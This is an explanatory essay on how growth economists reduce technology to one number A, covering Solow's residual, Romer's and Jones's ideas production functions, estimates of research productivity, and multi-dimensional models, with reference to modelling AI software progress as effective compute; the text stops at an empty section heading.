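# The single technology level in growth economics and its use as a model for effective compute

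## Solow's A: how technology became one number (1956–1957)

People who model AI takeoff, a period in which AI systems would do most of the work of improving AI, usually represent all progress in AI software as increases in a single number. They took this approach from growth economists, who since the 1950s have summarised a country's whole technology in one number, which they call the technology level and write as A.

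A became standard in growth economics because of two articles that Robert Solow, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published in 1956 and 1957. In *The Neoclassical Growth Model and Twentieth-Century Economics*, Boianovsky and Hoover largely credit these articles with making growth a major field of economic research. Solow later reminded an audience that the Australian economist Trevor Swan had also published the essentials of the growth model in 1956 (Dimand and Spencer 2009, *Trevor Swan and the Neoclassical Growth Model*).

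### The production function

A production function is a rule that gives the output a producer can get from given inputs. Solow's has two inputs, capital K (machines, buildings) and labour L, and one output Y:

Y = A · F(K, L)

Suppose a bakery has 8 ovens (K) and 27 bakers (L), and F = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3). Then F = 2 × 9 = 18, and with A = 1 the bakery makes 18 trays an hour. Doubling both ovens and bakers doubles output to 36 trays, which economists call constant returns to scale. Doubling only the ovens raises output to about 22.7 trays, because there are too few bakers to tend them. If a better way of baking doubles A, the original 8 ovens and 27 bakers make 36 trays.

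Functions of this shape, with fixed exponents that sum to one, are called Cobb–Douglas functions. Solow used them as one example among several. His 1956 article, *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, challenged an older model by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, in which production needs capital and labour in fixed proportions. In that model, if a country saves 12% of its income and needs 4 units of capital per unit of annual output, its capital can grow by 3% a year. If the labour force grows at any other rate, unemployed workers or idle machines accumulate. Solow showed that the need for this knife-edge balance disappears once producers can substitute capital for labour.

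Solow introduced A late in the article, among the extensions, and gave it about a page. Technology could in principle change the production function in any way, but he doubted that arbitrary changes would lead to systematic conclusions. For convenience, he used "an especially easy kind of technological change", in which a single growing scale factor, A, multiplies the whole function.

Solow's A was a convenience, but in his model it is the only source of lasting growth in output per worker. Suppose A grows at rate g, the labour force grows at rate n, and capital has the exponent α. On a balanced growth path, where every quantity grows at its own constant rate, a fixed saving rate makes capital and output grow at the same rate x. Then x = g + αx + (1−α)n, which gives x = n + g/(1−α), so output per worker grows at g/(1−α). If α is one third and g is 1% a year, output per worker grows at 1.5%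 a year. If g is zero, it stays constant on this path, and a higher saving rate raises only its level. The article prints a lower growth rate for output, n + αg/(1−α). This looks like a slip, because it leaves out the direct effect of A and is inconsistent with the article's own savings equation.

### Measuring A as a remainder

Nobody can observe A directly. Solow's second article, *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function* (1957), calculated its growth by subtraction. Output growth equals the growth of A plus the growth of each input, weighted by how strongly output responds to that input. Those weights can't be observed directly either, but if firms pay each input the value of what its last unit adds to output, each weight equals that input's share of total income, which national accounts record. Subtracting the weighted growth of inputs from output growth leaves the growth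 of A.

According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), capital input in American private nonfarm business grew 2.7% in 2025, labour input grew 1.1% and output grew 2.6%. The published totals imply weights of roughly three eighths for capital and five eighths for labour, so combined inputs grew by 0.375 × 2.7 + 0.625 × 1.1 = 1.7%. Subtracting this from output growth leaves 0.9%, or 0.8% in the bureau's own calculation from unrounded data. This is the growth in output per unit of combined inputs, which economists call total factor productivity (TFP) and usually use as the empirical stand-in for A.

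Others had computed such ratios before Solow. Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, traces the idea to 1937 and the first estimate to George Stigler in 1947. Solow's contribution was to derive the right index from the production function, which gave the remainder a theoretical meaning.

The result surprised Solow. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After* (1987), he recalled that American output per hour of work doubled between 1909 and 1949, and that about seven eighths of the increase could be attributed to "technical change in the broadest sense" and the remaining eighth to extra capital per worker.

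"Broadest" here covers more than technology. Edward Denison later split up the remainder, attributing 34% of the 3.1% annual growth in American business output between 1929 and 1982 to the growth of knowledge, 16% to better-educated workers, 11% to the movement of resources to more productive uses and 11% to economies of scale. Solow thought the estimate for economies of scale very insecure. Moses Abramovitz had already called the remainder a "measure of our ignorance". Hulten notes that, besides technical and organisational innovation, it includes measurement error, omitted variables and mistakes in the model.

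The size of the remainder also depends on how carefully economists measure the inputs. In 1967 Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches refined the measures of capital and labour, and the remainder almost disappeared. Denison replied that part of the gap between their estimate and his came from using different years, and part from their adjustment for how intensively firms used their machines. When both were corrected, the remainder was again far from zero.

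The sum also assumes that A and K are separate, which Solow also doubted. Much new technology reaches production only inside new equipment, so a country that invests faster may also adopt technology faster. By 1958 Solow had built a model that included this effect. It required tracking the age of every machine, and Denison concluded that the model explained nothing extra.

### What kind of number A is

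An ordinal measure gives only the order of things. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which is ordinal, diamond (10) scratches corundum (9), but the numbers don't measure how much harder diamond is. In a cardinal measure, such as length or weight, the differences or ratios between values are also meaningful.

An equation for dA/dt, the speed at which A changes, needs a cardinal A. If three successive states of technology are labeled 1, 2 and 4, technology doubles at each step. If they are labeled 1, 10 and 11, the order is the same, but technology first grows tenfold and then by only 10%. Someone who knows only the order therefore cannot tell whether technology is speeding up or slowing down.

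Solow's A has a cardinal meaning because output can be counted. In the 1956 article, technological change multiplies the output from every combination of inputs by A, so combinations that yielded equal output before still do. If the same ovens and bakers make twice as many loaves, A has doubled. Economists draw similar equal-level curves for consumers, joining bundles of goods that are equally satisfying, but they usually treat the numbers on those curves only as ranks.

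This works cleanly because Solow assumed an economy with only one commodity. With many goods, statisticians have to add up bread and computers at some set of prices and decide how much of a price rise reflects better quality. Small differences in these decisions compound over the years. American income per head rose from $765 on the eve of the Revolution to $26,847 in 1997, in 1992 dollars, a factor of 35, according to estimates in Hulten. An official commission reported in 1996 that the consumer price index overstated inflation by 0.6 percentage points a year because it missed quality improvements. If all prices had carried that bias since 1774, the starting figure would be $202 and the factor about 133. Hulten doubts that people were ever that poor. The A that economists compute from output data has the same problem.

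### One multiplier or several

A multiplies everything at once. A more general form gives each input its own multiplier:

Y = F(aK, bL)

Here a and b are factor-augmenting technology: doubling b has the same effect as doubling the number of workers. TFP growth is then an average of the growth rates of a and b, weighted by income shares. If a grows 1% a year, b grows 2%, and capital earns 40% of income, TFP grows 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6% a year. If capital's share rises to 50%, TFP growth falls to 1.5%, even though a and b are growing as fast as before. Hulten also points out that when technology favours one input, the index can be path dependent, meaning that its value at a given point depends on how the economy got there. Measured A could therefore change even if the economy returned to exactly where it started.

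Whether two multipliers can pass for one depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. Formally it is the percentage change in the ratio of inputs that firms choose when the relative price of those inputs changes by 1%. Three examples in the 1956 article span the range. Hold labour fixed, start with the two inputs in balance, and multiply capital by 100:

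- With fixed proportions (σ = 0), output does not rise at all, because labour is the bottleneck.
- In a Cobb–Douglas function with equal exponents (σ = 1), output rises tenfold.
- In the third example, Y = (√K + √L)² in its simplest form (σ = 2), output rises about thirtyfold.

In the Cobb–Douglas case, a and b combine into a single multiplier, so A captures their full effect on output. This doesn't work when σ is below 1. A technology that augments the plentiful input then raises output only a little, and an economist who recorded it as a rise in A would predict too large a gain.

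Solow opened the 1956 article with a test for assumptions. He wrote that all theory rests on assumptions that are not quite true, which is fine as long as the conclusions are not sensitive to them. An assumption that the conclusions are sensitive to is "crucial" and has to be reasonably realistic. The assumption of fixed proportions failed that test in the Harrod–Domar model, and the same test applies to the single A.

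### Ideas, software and compute

Only one bakery can use an oven at a time, but any number can use the same recipe at once, so economists call ideas nonrival. Coyle (2021), in *The idea of productivity*, adds that patents and paywalls can make ideas partly excludable, which means an owner can keep some people from using them. Nonrivalry explains why A is outside F. To double output, the bakery's owner doubles the ovens and the bakers but keeps the same recipe. If the recipe's quality also doubles, output quadruples, so inputs and ideas together have increasing returns.

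Software is nonrival in the same way, and the vocabulary of AI takeoff follows from this. Compute is computing power, counted in arithmetic operations. Developers use training compute to create a model, by adjusting its internal parameters until it performs well on data, and the finished model uses inference compute each time it runs. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a new training method reaches the old performance with half the operations, a given stock of chips counts as twice as much effective compute, and every chip can run the new method at once. Software efficiency thus takes the form of a factor-augmenting technology, with compute as the factor. It can differ between training and inference, since a method that reduces the compute needed to run a model may not reduce the compute needed to create it.

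### Solow's defence of aggregates

Economists attacked the aggregate production function from the start. Felipe and McCombie (2024) give the critics' side of the history in *The Aggregate Production Function and Solow's "Three Denials"*. In 1953, Joan Robinson of Cambridge University asked what unit "capital" is measured in. A steel mill and a delivery van share no physical unit, and adding up their money values makes the total depend on the rate of profit, which economists wanted the production function to help explain. Franklin Fisher then worked out the conditions under which many firms' production functions can be combined into a single function for the whole economy. Roughly, all firms must have the same technology except for the efficiency of their capital, no worker may specialise, and every firm must produce the same basket of goods, and no real economy comes close to meeting these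 conditions.

A good statistical fit does not show that an aggregate production function exists. Fisher simulated economies that had no true aggregate production function and found that a Cobb–Douglas function still fitted them well, as long as labour's share of income stayed roughly constant. Felipe and McCombie believe the profession forgot these results because of Solow's standing. Their explanation is contentious, but the results do not depend on it. Even Hulten, who defends productivity measurement, accepts that the meaning of A becomes ambiguous when the conditions for aggregation fail.

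Solow acknowledged the weakness of the aggregate production function. In the 1957 article, Solow conceded that talking seriously about one takes more than the usual "willing suspension of disbelief", and in 1966 called it either an illuminating parable or a mere device for handling data, to be dropped when it stopped working. Solow defended its use in the Nobel lecture by arguing that "one can not do macroeconomics without aggregative relationships" and that, for the moment, nothing could replace macroeconomics.

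Needing a number like A can justify using it, but not treating it as precise. Solow himself asked listeners to accept the productivity results as a qualitative truth and perhaps some guide to orders of magnitude. The finding that seven eighths of growth came from something other than capital can hold even if A is measured quite badly, but a forecast that depends on whether an exponent is just above or just below a threshold needs a more accurate measure. Solow's model made no such forecast because, as *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?* notes, it took the growth rate of A as given from outside. Accuracy became more important when Paul Romer and Charles Jones wrote equations in which research makes A grow.

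## Romer and Jones: one stock of ideas raised by research (1990–2020)

Solow had taken the growth of A as given. In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) attributed it to companies that pay for research because they expect to profit from it.

Romer had to explain how such companies recover the money they spend on research. In an example from 1990, a company spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. If rivals could copy the design freely, competition would push the price of a drive down to the cost of making one more, and sales would pay for the factory and its workers but not the engineers. Romer therefore assumed that inventors hold patents and charge more than the cost of production. The extra revenue pays for research, and the amount of research that companies find worthwhile determines how fast A grows.

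### A as a count of designs

In Romer's model every invention is a design for a new kind of capital good, such as a truck or a computer, and A is the number of designs that exist. Since A is a count, he saw "no conceptual problem" in measuring it.

Manufacturers combine labour with every kind of capital good that anyone has designed so far. If x₁ is the quantity of the first kind, x₂ the quantity of the second, and so on, and if the exponent is one third, the capital goods contribute

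x₁^(1/3) + x₂^(1/3) + … + x_A^(1/3)

and output is this sum multiplied by a term for labour. Every kind of good has the same exponent and the same weight, so all designs are equally useful. Because the terms simply add up, an extra truck neither raises nor lowers the value of an extra computer. Romer also assumed that every kind of good costs the same to build. Returns diminish within each kind, so companies do best by spreading their capital evenly over all of them.

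Suppose the economy has 64 units of capital. With one design, capital contributes 64^(1/3) = 4. With eight designs, there are 8 units of each kind, and together they contribute 8 × 8^(1/3) = 16. Eight times as many designs give four times the output from the same capital and labour. In general, the sum equals A^(2/3) × K^(1/3), which depends only on the number of designs, A, and total capital, K. As Romer pointed out, the result behaves just like the older growth model with labour-augmenting technology.

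This step works only if designs are symmetric. An economy whose only design is the steam engine and one whose only design is a slightly better door hinge both have A = 1, but in reality the first would produce far more. If designs differ in usefulness, or make one another more or less valuable, output depends on which designs the economy has as well as how many.

The additive form means that a new good is never a close substitute for an old one, so nothing becomes obsolete. Romer called this unrealistic, but he expected his general results to survive more careful modelling because they depend on ideas being nonrival and partly excludable. That seems right for results such as "the market does too little research", but his reasoning is less reassuring for anyone who wants to use the numerical value of A.

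### How research raises A

The model's second equation describes research:

dA/dt = δ · H · A

H is the human capital of researchers, meaning their accumulated education and training, and δ is a constant. Each unit of human capital produces δA new designs a year, whichever designs the researchers choose to work on, so at any given moment every design takes the same amount of human capital to produce. If δH is 0.02, an economy with 1,000 designs gains 20 in a year and an economy with 10,000 gains 200, so both grow at 2%.

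A is on the right-hand side because researchers learn from what already exists. A patent on a widget stops other companies from selling widgets, but their engineers can still read the patent and learn from it. An engineer today may have no more schooling than one a century ago, but gets more done because she can use what others have worked out since then.

A therefore represents both the range of goods that companies can build and the knowledge that researchers can draw on, and the model makes the two equal by assumption. The microscope and the electric toaster each add one to the range of goods and one to the stock of knowledge.

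Romer gave A an exponent of exactly one in the research equation because it was convenient and because he knew of no recent evidence that research opportunities were running out. He conceded that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". If each researcher's output rose less than in proportion to A, growth would slow. He wrote that whether this happens is an empirical question that theory can't settle.

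### Five times the researchers, the same growth

Dividing the research equation by A gives a growth rate of δH, so doubling the amount of research should permanently double the growth rate. Jones (1995) tested this prediction against the data in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, and it failed badly.

Jones first examined growth in American income per head. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of income per head from 1880 to 1929 and extended to 1987 overestimates the 1987 level by only about 5%. Income per head grew 1.81% a year before 1929 and 1.75% a year afterwards.

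The number of scientists and engineers doing research and development (R&D) in the United States rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. Romer's equation implies that TFP growth of 2% a year in 1950 would have risen to around 10% by the late 1980s. Actual TFP growth showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany, and it fell in France and Japan, where the number of researchers had also risen steeply.

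Growth rates are noisy, so Jones couldn't rule out a moderate rise. His 95% confidence interval for the change in American growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 ran from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88. A fivefold increase from 2% would be a rise of 8 points, well outside that interval, so the equation still fails.

Because ideas cross borders, American growth may depend on research done abroad as well as at home. Jones pointed out that research grew quickly in all four countries, so the problem remains when their researchers are counted together. The equation could still hold if something else had been reducing research productivity at just the right speed. Jones found that implausible as an unexplained coincidence, so he built a decline in research productivity into the equation.

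### The ideas production function

The repair changes the exponents. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, worked it out as a modified version of Romer's model. In the notation that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use for the two parameters, the ideas production function is

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

R is research effort, the amount of research work per year. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers working in parallel make only twice as much progress. The exponent 1−β gives the effect of existing ideas on new ones. Romer's equation is the case where λ = 1 and β = 0.

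When β is between 0 and 1, existing ideas help researchers add to A, but less than in Romer's model. When β is 1, existing ideas have no effect, and a researcher adds the same amount whatever the level of A. When β is above 1, each researcher adds less as A grows, as if earlier researchers had already found the easiest ideas.

To find the long-run growth rate g, divide both sides by A:

g = δ · R^λ / A^β

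On a balanced growth path g is constant, so the top and bottom of this fraction must grow at the same rate. R^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of R, and A^β grows at β times g. Setting the two equal gives

g = λ × (growth rate of research effort) / β

If research effort grows 4% a year, λ = 1 and β = 3.1, A grows by 4/3.1 ≈ 1.3% a year. The growth rate of A moves towards this value from either side. When A grows faster than this, A^β grows faster than R^λ and progress slows. When A grows more slowly, the reverse happens.

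Suppose a government doubles research effort and keeps it at twice its old path. Growth in A jumps from 1.3% to 2.6%, then drifts back to 1.3%. A ends up 2^(1/3.1) = 1.25 times as high as it would otherwise have been. A research subsidy therefore raises the level of A but not its long-run growth rate. This was a large change from Romer's model, which implied that a subsidy could raise growth permanently.

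Economists call theories of this kind semi-endogenous growth. Research inside the model produces the growth, but the long-run rate depends on how quickly research effort can expand, and in the very long run the number of researchers can't grow faster than the population. It did grow faster in the United States between 1950 and 1993, when the share of workers in R&D rose from about 0.25% to more than 0.75%, according to Jones (2002). That share can keep rising for a long time, but not forever. If it stopped rising and the population grew by 1% a year, the same parameters would give long-run growth of only 0.3% a year.

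### Constant effort and the knife-edge

With R held constant, the equation has an exact solution for any β other than zero. If A starts at A₀ and its initial growth rate is g₀, then after t years

A = A₀ · (1 + β·g₀·t)^(1/β)

and the growth rate has changed from g₀ to g₀/(1 + β·g₀·t). Take β = 3.1 and initial growth of 1.3%. Growth halves in about 25 years and is down to 0.26% after a century. A takes about 190 years to double, compared with 53 years at a steady 1.3%, and the next doubling takes more than 1,600 years. Technology never stops improving, but without more researchers the improvement becomes very slow.

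With β = 0, constant effort gives constant growth forever, as in Romer's model. This is a knife-edge case. Suppose growth starts at 2% with constant effort:

- If β = 0.1, growth has fallen to 1% after 500 years.
- If β = 0, growth is still 2%.
- If β = −0.1, growth accelerates until A becomes infinite, at year 500.

Solow had removed one knife-edge from growth theory, the fixed proportions of the Harrod–Domar model, and Romer's equation introduced another. Romer argued in its defence that assumptions about the distant future hardly affect the questions economists ask today. The example partly supports this, because if research effort is constant, a β of 0.1 would be almost impossible to tell from zero over a few decades. But if effort grows 4% a year and β is zero, the growth rate itself doubles every 17 or 18 years, which would have been obvious in the postwar data.

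Steady growth may be a special case. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out that growth has been roughly constant in industrialised countries over the past two centuries, but that world growth has accelerated over the long run. Jones's equation can accommodate this acceleration if research effort rises with A. Through most of history, better technology fed more people, who had more ideas. Jones cited work by Michael Kremer showing that such a model is consistent with the long history of world population. In industrialised countries this feedback has weakened because richer families no longer have more children. Trammell and Korinek review models in which AI does research, restoring a feedback from technology to research effort.

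### Measuring how fast ideas get harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated β. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of A divided by research effort, so if twice as many researchers produce the same percentage growth, research productivity has halved.

They used TFP for A when measuring the whole American economy. Research effort was harder to measure, because R&D budgets pay for equipment and materials as well as people, and because a dollar bought far more research in the 1930s. They therefore divided total spending by the wage of highly educated workers. If a country spends $10 billion on research and such workers earn $100,000 a year, its research effort is 100,000 researchers, even if some of the money bought microscopes.

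The whole-economy figures might also be explained by researchers being spread across more and more products, even if research on each product is as productive as ever. (Models with variety and quality as separate quantities formalise this.) Bloom and colleagues therefore also studied individual industries, products and firms. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. For this case, they measured research by dividing chip companies' research spending by wages, as before.

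| | Whole US economy | Moore's law |
|---|---|---|
| Period | since the 1930s | 1971–2014 |
| Measure of A | TFP | transistors per chip |
| Growth of A per year | about 1.65% | about 35% |
| Rise in research effort | 23-fold | 18-fold |
| Fall in research productivity per year | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Estimated β | 3.1 | 0.2 |

The last row is calculated from the two rates above it. With λ = 1, research productivity is δ/A^β, so it falls by β% for every 1% rise in A. β is therefore the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the growth rate of A, which is 5.1/1.65 = 3.1 for the whole economy and 6.8/35 = 0.2 for Moore's law.

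Research productivity fell by 5.1% a year, halving about every 13 or 14 years, and by a factor of 41 over the whole period. Most of this fall came from the 23-fold rise in research effort, and the rest from TFP growth dropping by a little under half. Ideas became harder to find, but the economy kept growing because the country kept adding researchers, though not quite fast enough to hold growth steady.

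The study found the same direction of change in fields from farming to medicine. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, attributes the study's fame more to this pattern across many fields than to its test of growth theory. The blog Nintil notes that Boeing and Hünermund (2020) applied the same method to Germany and China and found the same pattern there.

### Whether they measured effort correctly

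Dividing a research budget by wages gives the number of average researchers it could hire. But as a profession expands, it may have to take on less able people. Erdil and colleagues cite work by Ekerdt and Wu arguing that a wage adjustment fails to correct for this. If so, true effort has grown more slowly than measured effort, and research productivity has fallen less. If effort in the whole economy grew one percentage point a year more slowly than measured, the decline would be 4.1% a year and β would be about 2.5. To remove the decline altogether, the average researcher would have to have become 41 times less able since the 1930s, which is implausible.

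Other mistakes could have the opposite effect. Researchers in the 2010s had computers and used ideas from neighbouring fields and from abroad. If these inputs grew faster than spending, leaving them out would make research look more productive than it was.

Estimates of research productivity also depend on whose research is counted. For a chess program, Erdil and colleagues observe, one could count the people working on the leading chess programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. The narrow group usually starts small and grows much faster, so counting it gives a larger fall in research productivity. Moore's law has a similar problem, since a chip company's research budget also pays for work that has little to do with fitting more transistors on a chip. Bloom and colleagues knew about this problem and dropped cases where they couldn't match research to results, such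 as the falling price of light. That price reflects research on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, which they didn't know how to add up. Dropping such cases makes the remaining ones more reliable, but it leaves mainly technologies with a clear boundary in the sample.

A more basic worry is statistical. Erdil and colleagues suggest that any measure of effort should at least explain the path of A better than assuming that effort has no effect (λ = 0), and they report that measures often fail this test. Failing it doesn't show that research is useless, because when effort and technology both rise smoothly for decades, the data contain little evidence linking them. A precise-looking β may then rest on little more than two average growth rates.

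### Duplication or difficulty

The estimate of 3.1 also assumes that λ is 1, which means researchers never duplicate one another's work. If they do, part of the fall in research productivity comes from crowding and would have happened even if ideas had stayed as easy to find.

Crowding alone can't explain the fall in growth, because with β = 0 and any positive λ, a 23-fold increase in effort would have raised growth. But it could explain a large part of the fall. Erdil and colleagues cite two meta-analyses by Neves and Sequeira, which found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers and only weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas. In the notation used here, λ would be well below 1 and β fairly small.

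Data from a period of steady growth can't be used to estimate λ and β separately, because the long-run growth rate depends on them only through their ratio, λ/β, which Bloom and colleagues call the returns to research. The ratio is the same with λ = 0.2 and β = 0.62 as with λ = 1 and β = 3.1, and if effort grows 4% a year, both pairs give growth of 1.3%. If effort then stops growing, the growth rate halves in about 125 years with the first pair and about 25 years with the second. Predicting the effect of a sharp change in research effort, in either direction, therefore requires separate values for λ and β.

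### Whether TFP measures ideas

In Romer's model A is a count of designs, but nobody has such a count, so Jones and later Bloom and colleagues used TFP instead. TFP is a remainder, and changes in how economists calculate it affect the estimate of β. Erdil and colleagues give several examples, including a 2022 model in which Jones attributes part of productivity growth to better allocation of resources. That leaves less growth to attribute to ideas, which means the same research effort produced less progress and the estimated returns to research are lower.

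Estimates of TFP growth are extremely uncertain for some countries. One estimate for China has TFP growing 3.6% a year between 1978 and 2004, and another has it hardly growing at all, largely because the two start from different figures for Chinese output in 1978. American data are much less disputed, so this is a weak objection to the figure of 3.1, but a stronger one to applying the method wherever a published TFP series exists.

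### Harder compared with what

Some economists object to describing ideas as "harder" to find. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* responded to an early draft that put the rise in research effort for Moore's law at 25-fold. It noted that chip density had by then doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, an increase of more than 30 million times. The next doubling would add more than 30 million times as many transistors as the first, with 25 times as many researchers. Measured by transistors added, each researcher had become over a million times more productive. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asked why percentage growth should be the benchmark.

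Percentage growth is the benchmark because the claim under test was Romer's equation, in which a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth. The objection to the word is still fair for Moore's law, where β is 0.2, so the exponent on A is 0.8 and existing knowledge does help researchers add transistors. The objection fails for the whole economy. TFP roughly tripled while research productivity fell by a factor of 41, so each researcher's absolute contribution to TFP also fell, by a factor of more than ten.

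The contrast between 3.1 and 0.2 can also mislead because research productivity fell at similar rates in the two cases, by 5.1% and 6.8% a year. β is the decline in research productivity per percentage point of growth in A, and transistor counts grew about twenty times as fast as TFP, so their β is much smaller. Changing what A measures therefore changes β. If a chip's usefulness rises with the square root of its transistor count, usefulness grows half as fast as the count, and β is 0.4 when A measures usefulness.

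Erdil and colleagues propose that the equation suits a measure of technology that should eventually grow exponentially when research effort does. An economist can use this rule to choose between a quantity and its logarithm, but not between a quantity and its square root, because if one grows exponentially so does the other. For TFP, output sets the scale, as it did for Solow's A. A transistor count has no such link to output until someone works out how much more a chip with twice as many transistors can do.

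## Economists give technology several dimensions (1998–2024)

Romer's A is a single count of designs, so a new kind of product and a better version of an old one both add to the same number. In the late 1990s several growth theorists separated the two, describing technology by its variety (the number of different products) and its quality (how good each product is). This gave them another explanation for why growth had stayed flat while research effort rose fivefold. In some versions, government policy could again change the long-run growth rate, which Jones's equation had ruled out.

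### Twice the researchers, twice the products

Young (1998), in *Growth without Scale Effects*, built on a 1935 observation by Seabury Gilfillan, a museum curator, that inventors often solve the same problem in many ways. For example, a book from 1901 described 20 mechanisms that did the job of the linkage James Watt designed to guide a piston rod, and a later book listed 18 radically different methods of contraception. Young argued that a larger market can support more of these parallel solutions, and that each one then needs its own researchers to keep improving it.

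Suppose 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, and ten researchers can improve a product by 2% a year. If the population doubles, and the numbers of researchers and products double with it, each product still has ten researchers and still improves by 2% a year. An economist who divided growth by total research effort would conclude that research productivity had halved, although no product had become harder to improve.

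In Young's model, companies decide how much to improve a product by comparing how steeply research costs and sales each rise with quality. Neither depends on the size of the market, so companies in a market twice as large choose the same rate of improvement. The extra profits instead attract new companies until there are twice as many products. The wider choice benefits consumers, raising output per person by 19% if the elasticity of substitution between products is 5, and growth then returns to its old rate.

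This result depends on the assumption that better products make further improvements easier, but that having more products does not make new ones easier to invent. When Young gave variety the same advantage as quality, larger economies grew faster again. Young also called the exact cancellation a knife-edge case, because a larger market could speed up or slow down quality growth if it changed how strongly customers respond to quality.

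Dinopoulos and Thompson (1998), in *Schumpeterian Growth without Scale Effects*, extended Young's analysis with a model in which the population grows. In Howitt's (1999) model, from *Steady endogenous growth with population and R & D inputs growing*, the economy's growth rate stays constant while population and research keep growing, because new products divide up the growing demand, so the reward for any single innovation does not rise. Economists call these theories Schumpeterian, after Joseph Schumpeter. A research subsidy permanently raises growth in Howitt's model, whereas in Young's a proportional subsidy only leads to more products.

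Some evidence supports the theory. Laincz and Peretto, in *Scale effects in endogenous growth theory*, used the number of American workplaces as a stand-in for the number of products. Between 1964 and 2001 the total number of research staff rose, but the number per workplace had no long-run trend. However, a workplace is a crude proxy for a product. Spreading research across more products also can't be the whole explanation, because Bloom and colleagues found research productivity falling even within single product lines such as computer chips.

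### How many coincidences the theory needs

Jones (1998), in *Growth*, replied that the number of products has to rise in exact proportion to population. Suppose instead that it rises as population to the power m, and population grows tenfold. If m is 0.9, the number of products rises about eightfold and each product gets 26% more researchers. Quality growth then rises with population, the prediction the data had already refuted. If m is 1.1, each product gets 21% fewer researchers. Quality growth eventually falls to zero, and lasting growth again depends on population, as in Jones's own model. Policy therefore affects long-run growth only if m is exactly 1 and, as Romer had assumed, β is exactly zero in research on quality.

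Li (1999), in *Endogenous vs. Semi-endogenous Growth in a Two-R&D-Sector Model*, pointed out that the Schumpeterian models mostly ignored the effect of one kind of knowledge on research into the other. For example, the laser was a new product, and surgeons' use of it was an improvement that built on it. Li's model has two stocks of knowledge, which can be written as A₁ for variety and A₂ for quality. With R₁ and R₂ for the research effort devoted to each, and no duplication, the equations are

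growth of A₁ = δ₁ · R₁ / (A₁^β₁₁ · A₂^β₁₂)

growth of A₂ = δ₂ · R₂ / (A₁^β₂₁ · A₂^β₂₂)

There are now four versions of β. For example, β₁₂ is the percentage by which growth in A₁ falls, with effort unchanged, when A₂ rises by 1%. If β₁₂ is negative, a higher A₂ helps researchers who work on A₁.

As in Jones's model, the top and bottom of each fraction must grow at the same rate on a balanced growth path. If both kinds of research effort grow at rate n, then

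n = β₁₁ · g₁ + β₁₂ · g₂

n = β₂₁ · g₁ + β₂₂ · g₂

These are two equations with two unknowns, g₁ and g₂. If n is 1%, β₁₁ and β₂₂ are both 1, and β₁₂ and β₂₁ are both 0.5, each stock grows by 0.67% a year. A subsidy that moves researchers from work on one stock to work on the other, or that permanently increases their number, leaves these rates unchanged.

Policy can change long-run growth only if the two equations are identical, which leaves one growth rate undetermined. This requires two separate coincidences, β₁₁ = β₂₁ and β₁₂ = β₂₂. The Schumpeterian models assume both. In Li's summary, more products dilute both kinds of research equally and higher quality hinders neither, so both equations reduce to n = g₁. Li (2002), in *Growth and scale effects*, extended the argument to any number of stocks. Computers, for instance, improve through faster chips, larger memories and flatter screens.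 With k stocks, policy can affect long-run growth only if at least k coincidences hold.

Li's result supports Jones's conclusion that long-run growth depends on how fast research effort grows, but Li's equations have several stocks where Jones's had one. Li also thought it was too early to consider the question settled. How much a company learns from other people's research depends on what it spends on training and laboratories, so economic incentives may change the exponents and might push them towards the special values.

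### A test on American data

The rival theories differ on what steady growth requires. In Jones's theory, research effort has to keep growing at a steady rate. In the Schumpeterian theory, a country only has to keep spending a steady share of its income on research, because the number of products grows along with the economy. Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, compared these predictions with American data from 1950 to 2000.

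Productivity growth had no trend over the half-century. The number of researchers kept rising, but its growth rate fell by more than two-thirds, which in Jones's theory should eventually have slowed productivity growth. Research spending stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% of GDP from 1957 to 2000, as the Schumpeterian theory requires.

Ha and Howitt also ran two formal tests, first checking for cointegration. Two series that both drift upwards are cointegrated if some fixed combination of them keeps returning to the same level. They found cointegration between research spending and GDP, but not between research effort and productivity. For the second test, they fitted both models to the data up to 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995 and forecast the remaining years. The average error was 8.51 for Jones's theory and 4.35 for the Schumpeterian one. Jones's theory kept predicting a slowdown while productivity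 growth was rising.

These results are weaker than they look, and Ha and Howitt considered none of their tests decisive. Over the whole period, neither model fitted productivity much better than a straight line did. The forecasts also end in 2000, during a boom that some economists already considered temporary. The comparison of trends depends on what counts as research. Space and defence made up more than half of American research spending in some years. Without them, the growth rate of the number of researchers no longer falls significantly, and research spending rises as a share of GDP, so the trends favour Jones's model. Ha and Howitt preferred to include this research because it contributed much to the computer and aircraft industries, and their cointegration and forecasting results still favoured the Schumpeterian theory when they excluded it.

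Later economists have not agreed either. Herzer warned that the usual tests can wrongly find the research share of GDP to be stable if they include too few time lags. Using methods meant to avoid this error, Herzer found strong evidence for semi-endogenous growth. A survey, *The decades-long dispute over scale effects in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2019), concluded that the evidence supports the opposing theory but that the theoretical dispute continues. The two mechanisms may also operate together. *Combining semi-endogenous and fully endogenous growth* (2017) presents a model in which either can dominate in the long run, depending on how easily one substitutes for the other.

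### Separate multipliers for labour and capital

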